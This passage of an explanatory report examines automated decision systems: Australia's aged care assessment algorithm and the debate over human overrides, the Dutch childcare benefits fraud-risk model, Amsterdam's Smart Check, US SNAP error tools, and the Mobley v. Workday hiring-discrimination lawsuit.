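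That worry applies to the override that senators proposed. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026), assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Few applicants would object to getting too much care, so overrides would mostly increase spending. Anita Green, a Labor senator, argued that "unfettered discretion" could undermine fairness and slow access to care.

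Both arguments favour a common standard, but neither shows that this formula ranks people correctly. If it underrates dementia, for example, its results will be consistent across states and assessors but unfair to people with dementia. A limited budget also doesn't require a ban on overrides. The government could let assessors override the formula with written reasons, compare how often each assessor does so, and set aside money for the cost.

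The tool may also be less consistent than the department hopes, because people still supply the answers. As Pugh put it, the IAT "is only as strong as the information entered into it". When a proud man says he is managing fine, one assessor may question him further, while another accepts his answer over the telephone. The formula then gives him two different levels, and neither assessor can correct the result directly.

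Two people with the same needs may also have different funding because one applied before November 2025 and the other afterwards. The department considered it impractical to reassess people who already had packages, so it moved them to Support at Home without a new assessment.

### What the trials tested

The department defends the algorithm by citing 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed later changes to it. Liao reports evidence to a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 trial tested the questions rather than the algorithm.

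It began in April 2023, ran for three months and produced 22,002 assessments. Its main purpose was to collect data that the department could use to refine the classification system. The consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed whether the data were fit for that purpose. The department has released part of the review, along with its emails about the override.

The consultants mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that worked alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 and did not set funding directly. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. Their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and they urged the department to validate the data further before acting on their opinion.

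They also found that the data were thin in places. The depression scale and two incontinence scales each had results for fewer than 3% of participants (at most 660 people), probably because the others didn't meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors used the cognition tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were. The later assessments may have filled such gaps, but the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

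Open Forum points out that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the algorithm combines the results. More data of the same kind would not solve this. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. The problem should be smaller in practice, because assessors use only the tests a person needs, and with three tests the figure is 86%. A slight misreading also may not change a person's level. But no study has measured how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need, so nobody knows how often the final level is wrong.

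A direct test would not be hard to design. Two experienced assessors could separately judge the same few hundred applicants without seeing the algorithm's results. If the algorithm's results differed from each assessor's about as often as the assessors' differed from each other, the department would have a good case that the algorithm does no worse than a person. If the algorithm assigned lower levels of care than both assessors in a large share of cases, or only for people with certain conditions, that would show where it needed correcting.

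An override would also supply some of this evidence, because each use would record a case where a trained person disagreed with the formula. Officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged a result.

### What the review requests reveal

People who think their classification is wrong can ask the department to review it. Liao counts 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. That is about ten times the old monthly rate. Publicity and the upheaval of a new programme may explain some of the increase.

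| Position in early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |
| Total | 989 |

The department had changed the decision in 22% of the 606 review requests it had finalised, but many of those requests ended without a judgement on the merits. Among the 224 in which it either affirmed or changed the decision, it changed 59%. By the time of the earlier Senate hearing, it had changed the decision in 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13%. Among the reviews finalised between the two counts, the rate was about 25%.

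These percentages don't measure the tool's error rate. People ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, so their cases should contain more errors than average. A review may also succeed because an assessor entered a wrong answer or the person's health has changed, and neither is a fault in the formula.

The small number of requests is not reassuring either, because many applicants are frail or have dementia and may not be able to contest a decision without help. They may also not know which level a human assessor would have given them. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, there were well over 100,000 in those seven months, and fewer than 1% led to a request.

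Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of what it considers incorrect results. Providers are not neutral, because they earn more when their clients have more funding. However, complaints about motor neurone disease did persuade the government. The disease progressively paralyses people and can worsen quickly, and the tool repeatedly underestimated how urgent these cases were. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

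This exception helps them, but it covers only a named diagnosis. Someone without that diagnosis who is declining just as fast must rely on the ordinary questions to show it. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, wants the system to consider how a person's circumstances change over time, not only their condition on the day of the assessment.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the fight over an override

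The Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) warned that the inquiry might miss the central issue if it looked only at complaints and not at the algorithm. The concern was at least partly justified, because the Ombudsman's report of 26 October neither checked the algorithm's results against clinical judgement nor measured how common wrong results were.

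The Ombudsman did find that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Public information didn't adequately explain how an assessor's entries produced a result, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people affected by automated decisions a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and to give the public access to the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

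Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt. The comparison is fair on secrecy and the lack of a human check. But Robodebt was unlawful, whereas the aged care legislation requires delegates to accept the algorithm's classification. A person given the wrong level therefore can't overturn it just by showing that no human judged her case, and restoring that judgement is up to Parliament.

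The Ombudsman recommended that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The Senate had already passed a similar bill on 2 July 2026, co-sponsored by the Greens, the conservative Coalition and Pocock, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would restore the override, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm had got it wrong. But Labor, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, opposed the bill there and moved to shut down debate on it.

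The government prefers a narrower route. Assessors would send unusual cases to the System Governor, the office on whose behalf the department's delegates act. The System Governor could then change a result in exceptional circumstances. The government expects this to begin in January 2027, fourteen months after automated decisions began. It has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

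The narrower route would do more to control spending, because one office would apply one standard. But the assessor who met the person can only refer the case, and someone who has never met her will decide it. How much the route protects people will depend on how the department defines "exceptional". It could catch most of the errors if the formula goes wrong mainly for rare conditions. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, says the formula consistently underrates people. If she is right, the typical person it underrates will not count as exceptional, so the route will not help her.

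### Disability budgets

Australia is moving towards a similar method for disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) gives each participant a budget, and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that computer-guided planning tools will generate it. A person will still assess the participant's support needs first. Critics call this "robo-planning".

Much as in aged care, an assessor describes a participant's needs and a formula sets the budget. Here too, the budget can be wrong even if the assessor describes the needs perfectly, because the formula may give too little weight to one of them. For example, two people may need the same number of hours of help, but one of them needs it in short visits through the night, which is harder to arrange and probably costs more. If the budget didn't cover those visits, a planner could adjust it if she had the power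 to override the formula, but otherwise she could only help the participant choose which visits to give up.

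## How do fraud-risk scores harm people when officials still sign the decisions?

In the Netherlands, a fraud-risk score contributed to a scandal over which the government resigned in January 2021. Such scores ought to be among the safer uses of software, because they only determine whose file an official opens, and the official usually has full power to approve the claim. A care formula, by contrast, fixes what a person gets.

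### How past cases become a score

Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, built a risk model in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits. Robodebt and MiDAS ran on fixed rules, but this was a statistical model that learned from examples. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how it worked:

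1. Staff listed features of an application that might go with mistakes, such as family income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery.
2. They fed in thousands of old applications that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect.
3. The software worked out which features separated the two groups, and where the dividing line lay. It might find, for instance, that mistakes became more common once the nursery was over 10 kilometres away.
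4. It gave more weight to the features that separated the groups most clearly. Some features lowered the score.
5. Each month, before the office paid anyone, the software scored every draft decision from 0 to 1. The new applications and changes with the highest scores went to officials.

The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The number of cases the office checked depended on how many officials were free, so a score that led to a check one month might not the next.

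The model predicted mistakes rather than fraud. Its examples of incorrect applications included both parents who had miscounted their childcare hours and parents who had invented them. Officials had also judged some of the old cases wrongly, reducing a parent's benefit because she hadn't sent in her documents or the office had failed to record them properly. The office kept adding checked cases to the examples, so the model probably learned in part from officials' errors and became better at finding people who struggle with paperwork. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, but this would not have fixed the problem if officials judged them the same way.

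### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a model trained on perfect examples can flag mostly innocent people if fraud is rare. In the earlier example of a benefit with 100,000 claims, 2% were improper and nearly three in four flags were wrong. If only 1% are fraudulent, and the model still catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 85% of flags are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
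|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15%. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent ones. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraudulent claims the model catches and *f* the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

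*b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

For half the flags to be right in this example, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of honest claims instead of 5%.

An agency may still want such a model, because checking 100 flagged people would find about 15 frauds, compared with one in 100 random checks. The effect on the 4,950 honest people who are flagged depends on how the agency checks them. If an official compares their files with payroll records and closes the cases, they may never know they were flagged. If the agency withholds their money until they prove their case, they go without it so that the agency can stop 900 frauds. An official who has heard that the model catches 90% of fraud may also assume that nine in ten flagged people are guilty, and read their documents with suspicion.

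### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

#### What the model did

Toeslagen used the model from April 2013 to November 2019. According to a second letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), officials, never the model, decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit. From 2014 to 2019, they checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected across both benefits.

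But being selected harmed people even if the official found nothing wrong, because the office held back the payment until someone had dealt with the case. New applicants sometimes waited several months, which could put them in financial trouble. Existing claimants kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for. Nobody considered whether holding back the money was reasonable in the particular case, so that decision was unsupervised, even though an official made the next one.

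Officials saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. Not seeing the score may have given them some protection against automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output, but they also couldn't ask about whatever had raised it. A mother who used a nursery near her work could easily have explained why it was far from her home, but nobody knew that the distance mattered. In 2021 the office tested a replacement on 500 rent-benefit applications, and officials knew why they had received each case and told the claimant the reason.

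One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though never by enough to get someone selected on that ground alone. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff included the indicator partly because they had found more mistakes in foreigners' applications, and partly because of a recent fraud in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

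The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in 2020 that the model's nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality matters to a childcare claim because it helps establish whether the claimant lives in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence, according to the authority's report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it did not select people for checks by nationality, and did not correct that statement until 2019.

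The office had already dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. Dropping it earlier would probably have changed little. The Ministerie van Financiën concluded in its 2022 letter that most selected people would still have been in the highest-risk group if they had scored differently on any one feature. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality because it measured how long the person had been in the country.

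The people selected were disproportionately single, poor and without Dutch nationality. This is partly because families with low incomes get the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out that the model was also biased.

#### What the law and the officials did

The office paid childcare benefit in advance and could reclaim it later. Until the end of 2019 it applied the rules strictly, so an official could stop the benefit and demand full repayment if some information was missing or the parent had left a small part of her own contribution unpaid. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent owes €2,000. If she paid only €1,900, the office could demand the whole €10,000 back because she was €100 short.

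The model was supposed to prevent large debts by catching mistakes early in the year. The Ministerie van Financiën conceded in 2021 that the checks had often caused large debts instead, because the rules attached such heavy consequences to small errors. The damage came from the law and from officials who enforced it to the letter, and a parent picked at random for a check would have faced the same demand for repayment.

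Officials also discriminated without using the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to fight organised benefit fraud, and the team mostly investigated childcare agencies. From that July, staff ran monthly searches on applicants' nationality, and in two investigations they requested a list of everyone with a particular nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality in this way was discriminatory too. The national ombudsman had already concluded in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh.

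The Dutch fraud-risk model ran for less than seven years and accused nobody, but many accounts attribute all of this harm to it. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes an automated system that was used for more than a decade and led to more than 20,000 parents being falsely accused of fraud. The model did make some people much more likely to be checked, and it tended to pick those who could least afford to repay a year's benefit. That is a serious harm, but a fairer model would have left the ruinous repayments in place and spread them more evenly.

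The two causes were partly connected, though. Officials attached the risk score to reports of suspected abuse, and the staff who screened these reports could pass the score on to the organised-fraud investigators. The ministry denied this to parliament in December 2021 and had to correct itself four months later. The score was also used to select addresses for inspection by joint enforcement teams and in inquiries into terrorist financing. Officials in these settings might well have treated a high score as evidence of fraud, although it meant only that an application resembled others containing mistakes.

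#### The families and the compensation

Some of the families lost their children to foster care as well as their money. Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck's daughters, aged 12 and 13, recently came home from a foster family, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The government had promised to review the files of all the children removed from affected families, but in September 2026 it emerged that it would not do so for now. Without that review, it is hard to know how many removals the debts helped cause, since families can have other problems too.

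By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to MPs. Each gets at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that after a full assessment of their case, and the average was about €40,400. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, including €1.7 billion for this compensation. The operation also deals with parents' debts, further damages and wider support, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion for it in total.

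The number of genuine victims may be much lower than the number the ministry recognised. Seven people closely involved in assessing the parents told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 of them as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie* (2026). If they are right, at most about 24,000 of the recognised parents were genuine victims. The ministry will not ask for the compensation back. Senior officials and ministers ignored internal warnings about the problem, which delayed help for the genuine victims.

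Compensation has been severely delayed. Courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five. Claims for further damage, such as ill health, are now the main bottleneck. Four in five parents take these claims to a foundation that settles about 300 a month but needs to settle at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The government wants to finish by the end of 2027 but expects to miss that date, and each extra year would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

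### Why a court stopped SyRI

The childcare model was in use for years before outsiders could examine it. Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined data from different public bodies to identify people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

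The court's main objection was that nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI worked. As JUSTICE summarises the ruling, the government did not disclose the risk models, indicators or data even to the judges, and citizens did not know how it was processing their information. The state may intrude on private life for a good reason, such as fighting fraud, but it has to show that the intrusion is proportionate. The judges could hardly weigh the model's benefits against its harms without seeing it.

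The court also warned that SyRI might discriminate against poor people and migrants, but it did not find that SyRI had done so. The documented harm was the intrusion on privacy. The ruling helps claimants because they do not have to prove that a secret system flagged them wrongly, which is nearly impossible while the system remains secret.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid both problems. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to flag social assistance applications that deserved a closer look, and the city described it in a public register. Amsterdam had reason to be careful, since Rotterdam had ranked welfare recipients on features that included their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

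The Municipality of Amsterdam trained Smart Check on historical data and limited it to 15 features. The model labelled each application "research-worthy" or not, and an employee checked the label. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, people can inspect how this type of model works, and its features excluded sensitive ones such as nationality. Even so, the first version wrongly flagged migrants and men too often.

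The city then reweighted the training data. Suppose officials had considered 30% of past applications from migrants worth investigating, but 20% of those from other people. Reweighting makes the investigated migrant cases count for less and the investigated cases from other people count for more, until the two rates match. The model is then less likely to rely on features that merely correlate with being a migrant.

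The correction worked on the old data, and the city tested the new version on real applications from April to July 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It also performed worse than before. The city had hoped the model would reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly led to more. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) describe the project and its failure in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*.

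One possible reason is that new applicants differ from past ones, so a correction that balances the past cases may overcorrect when applied to new applicants. A more basic problem is that the model learned which applications officials had once thought suspicious, and reweighting cannot show whether the officials were right. To find out, the city would have had to thoroughly investigate a random sample of applicants, including people nobody suspected.

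The known harm was small. Some people faced an unnecessary investigation, and the city abandoned the model instead of explaining away the results. I think this supports running pilots more than it counts against fair models in general, because one short trial in one city can't show that nobody could build a better model.

### Food assistance in the United States

American states are now buying similar tools for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people pay for groceries. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while the states decide who gets them. Under a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, and 35 states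 could have to contribute based on that year's figures.

A state that distributes US$2 billion in benefits a year would pay US$300 million at a 15% share and US$100 million at a 5% share. Million-dollar software looks cheap by comparison. Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions* notes that the law also reduces the federal contribution to administrative costs. This makes it harder to hire more caseworkers instead.

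| Place | What it has bought or uses | What staff do with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules | Review possible errors before approving a case |
| Nevada | Risk scores from the software company SAS, for about US$1 million | Check the cases with the highest scores first |
| West Virginia | The same SAS product, for nearly US$900,000 | Due to be fully in use by early 2027 |
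| Florida | US$4 million approved for machine learning | Not yet clear |
| New York City | AI that finds mismatched calculations | Receive the mismatches before processing a case |

The New York entry comes from ArcaMax and the others from Blake. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their tools help caseworkers, who still make the decisions. If the caseworkers have time to examine each flag and can dismiss it, the tools are decision support.

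Michigan's tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found US$150,000 in potential payment errors, an average of less than US$9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked Michigan for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Michigan's use of MiDAS gives the request some weight.

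The feared harm has not been documented so far. Nevada reports no wrongful denials or delays from its system, although a state has little reason to look hard for them. No published figures show that an AI flag has caused an eligible family to lose food assistance.

The fear comes mainly from the error rate used to set the new penalties. It counts overpayments and underpayments, but not wrongful refusals of eligible people, which the government measures separately. Suppose a family is entitled to US$500 a month. If a caseworker approves US$600, the state's error rate goes up. If she refuses the claim because she is unsure about a flagged payslip, the family gets nothing and the main rate does not change. Even a caseworker who cares about the family can learn that her managers mind overpayments more than wrongful refusals.

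There is still a good case for reducing payment errors. Rachidi (2026) argues in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* that low-income households suffer most from improper payments. An underpaid family has less to eat, and an overpaid one may have to return money it has already spent. A tool that caught such mistakes before the first payment would help both.

States with particularly high error rates can delay the penalties for up to two years, according to CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*. A state just above the threshold for a delay could therefore lose money by improving slightly. Congress could remove the more dangerous incentive by counting wrongful denials in the error rate that determines what a state pays. States could also publish how many flags their caseworkers dismiss, and have a second caseworker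 recheck a random sample of the flagged claims that were denied.

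## Do hiring systems reject applicants nobody has looked at?

Employers sometimes reject job applicants without anyone opening their applications. Workday, which supplies workforce software to more than 10,000 companies, told a court in March 2025 that employers can set its recruitment software to reject people automatically. Applicants can't tell whether anyone read their application, because the employer usually sends only a short email without reasons. By contrast, an American state that refuses a family food assistance has to send a written notice, and the family can ask for a hearing.

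### From upload to rejection email

According to Workday's brief, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) and the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), an application can go through these steps:

1. The applicant follows a job advert from a site such as LinkedIn to the employer's Workday page, creates an account, and uploads a CV or types in the details.
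2. She answers questions that the employer has set. Some may be knock-out questions, where one wrong answer ends the application. An employer can, for example, reject everyone who is unwilling to move to the job's location.
3. For some jobs she also takes an assessment or a personality test.
4. If the employer has turned on a feature called Candidate Skills Match, the software parses her CV, which means that it picks out information from the text, in this case her skills. It compares them with the skills in the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or reports that it could not score her.
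5. Recruiters look at as many applications as they like, in whatever order they like.
6. The software emails the people the employer has rejected, one at a time or in bulk. After a wrong answer to a knock-out question, it can send the email immediately or hold it back for a while.

The skills label comes from AI, whereas knock-out questions are fixed rules that the employer writes. Many of these rules are sensible, such as a haulage firm requiring its drivers to have a licence. But applicants can't explain their answers. Someone who lives an hour away and is happy to commute may truthfully answer that she won't move, and the software then rejects her for a job she could have done.

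Recruiters can also reject people without reading their applications, even if they haven't set up any automatic rejection. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. The recruiter opens the applications with the best labels first and stops after 60, when she has ten people to interview. She then sends the other 340 a bulk rejection. Those rejections are unsupervised even though she clicked the button, as in the ICO's example of the manager who barely glanced at candidates marked red.

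An application may go unread for reasons other than a low score. Workday says some employers read every application, while others read only those from applicants with a personal recommendation.

### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often hiring systems reject applicants nobody has looked at. Much of the survey evidence comes from companies that sell hiring software, which benefit if employers believe their competitors have already automated. Neutral researchers would also have trouble getting an accurate figure from a survey, because employers can misjudge their own systems, as the ICO found. The figure also depends heavily on whether a survey counts rejections based on knock-out questions.

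Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications since September 2020. Recruiters read some of these carefully, but if even 1% were rejected unread, that is 11 million applications.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's claim that 112 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had turned on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 had not. By that count, fewer than one in five had turned one on. These employers are not a random sample, and those that had not turned on the features could still have used knock-out questions or left applications unread.

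### A written age limit and a learned bias

In the clearest documented case of automatic rejection, *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American laws against job discrimination, sued an online tutoring company over software that rejected applicants above set ages. Applicants would find it hard to discover a fixed rule like this. Once someone does find it, the age limit in the settings is enough to show that the rule treats older people worse, without any statistics.

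A model that learns from past cases can disadvantage a group without an explicit instruction to do so. Amazon tried a recruiting algorithm that looked neutral but disadvantaged women, and later abandoned it. Lawyers still cite the case as an example of this problem. A model can pick up on features that correlate with race or age, such as a postcode, a college or a graduation year. Deleting an applicant's age from the data doesn't help much if her CV shows that she graduated in 1995.

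### The four-fifths rule

If there is no written rule, the evidence has to come from the results. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. American agencies look for it with a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's pass rate by that of the group with the highest pass rate, and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning sign.

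Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply, and a screening tool passes 60 of the younger and 30 of the older applicants. The ratio is

(30 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = 0.5.

That is far below 0.8. The tool would have had to pass at least 48 older applicants to reach the threshold.

The rule can flag a gap that arose by chance when few people apply. If only ten people from each group apply, and six younger and three older ones pass, the ratio is still 0.5, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. The rule can also miss a real problem if someone applies it to one stage at a time. If the knock-out questions, the test and the skills score each have a ratio of 0.9, each stage looks acceptable, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

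A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, either. In an age discrimination case, the employer can argue that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as a qualification the job requires.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of these ideas is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed against Workday in February 2023. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against him or anyone else.

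#### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and has been turned down for all of them. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

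He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and disproportionately screen out people who are Black, over 40 or disabled. His CV shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could in principle have inferred his race and approximate age.

The email sent at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that nobody read the application, but much weaker evidence of bias. A knock-out question would produce the same email without any AI, and the reason for the rejection might have nothing to do with race or age.

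A hundred rejections are stronger evidence of bias when more applicants normally pass the first screening. If one in ten passes, the chance that an average applicant fails 100 times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If only one in fifty passes, the chance is about 13%, and many people would have Mobley's experience without any bias. Both figures assume that the outcome of each application is independent of the others, which may not be true when the same vendor's software scores them all.

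#### What Workday answers

Workday says it only sells software. Its customers choose which features to turn on, set the conditions for automatic rejection and decide whom to hire. They can open any application and ignore the AI's output. The company told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability.

Workday's answer is stronger on automatic rejection than on bias. If its software automatically rejects applicants only under conditions that employers set, Workday can reasonably argue that these are the employers' decisions. But a tool that can't identify age may still score older people lower, for instance because their CVs describe the same skills in older terms.

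The court also relied on Workday's own advertising when it let the case continue. The company's website promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

Workday has also questioned the plaintiffs' accounts. Mobley had records or memory of only 20 of the jobs he had applied for, and he sometimes left relevant experience off his CV. Four other people who joined the case early admitted applying for jobs they weren't qualified for, and one of them had got a job at Target through Workday. These admissions make a long run of rejections less surprising, but they matter less to the disparate impact claim, which depends on how the tools treat older and younger applicants as groups.

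#### When a vendor is an employer's agent

American discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software vendor can be such an agent if employers give it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether a person or a program carries out the task.

Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about an imaginary vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who buy it. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be.

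The ruling treats a vendor as an agent when its software takes part in judging who should go forward, so it does not cover every program that an employer uses to reject people. If a manager sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program is not responsible, because the program only carried out the manager's rule. Vendors would presumably not be responsible for knock-out questions either.

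Lin dismissed two of Mobley's other claims. She found that he had not shown grounds for thinking that Workday meant to discriminate, and that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers.

#### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets people who were treated alike join one case. It is open to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but did not recommend them. A "low" skills label that reached the employer could be enough, even if the AI did not automatically reject the applicant.

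Lin reasoned that applicants are injured when they lose the chance to compete on equal terms, so someone whose application a recruiter never opened because of a ranking can ask for the practice to be stopped without proving that she would have got the job. She may have to prove more to receive money. The bar for approving a provisional collective is also low, and the approval's only direct effect was to let people receive notice of the case and join it.

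Three rulings in 2026 settled further preliminary points:

- On 6 March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as well as employees, against disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite.
- On 22 June, she let claims under California law proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California, and under that state's law an agent can be liable for its own conduct even if the employer is not. Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who alleges that such tools can infer illness from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery.
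- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The age claim therefore remains at risk, because a higher court could side with the two appeals courts. News reports have tended to overstate these rulings. On a motion to dismiss, a court decides whether the plaintiff would have a case if everything he alleged were true. Employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the March order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

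More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break it up into individual cases and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

One of Workday's new arguments, which sounds persuasive, is that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had a disputed feature turned on. If the AI were to blame, one might expect the plaintiffs to do better where the feature was off.

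Most applications fail whether or not the employer uses the feature, so even a large difference is hard for applicants to notice. Suppose employers without the feature interview 3% of older applicants, and employers with it interview 1.5%. An older applicant who sent 100 applications to each group would get about three interviews from the first and one or two from the second, and would probably describe both as constant rejection. A better test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and off.

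### Who has the numbers?

That test, like the four-fifths rule, requires knowing how many older and younger people applied and how many in each group passed. A rejected applicant knows only her own result. She usually doesn't know who else applied, how old they were or whether the employer used AI.

Mobley's lawyers could not get the figures from Workday even through a federal lawsuit. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied two of the lawyers' requests on 29 May 2026, including one for the data from Workday's own bias tests. That data is confidential because Workday's lawyers selected it and used the results to give legal advice.

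The plaintiffs' second request was for the applicants' data. Beeler found that Workday had no right to demand it from its customers. When the plaintiffs asked employers for the data, some told them to get it from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work the problem out together. She did order Workday to hand over documents about its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools.

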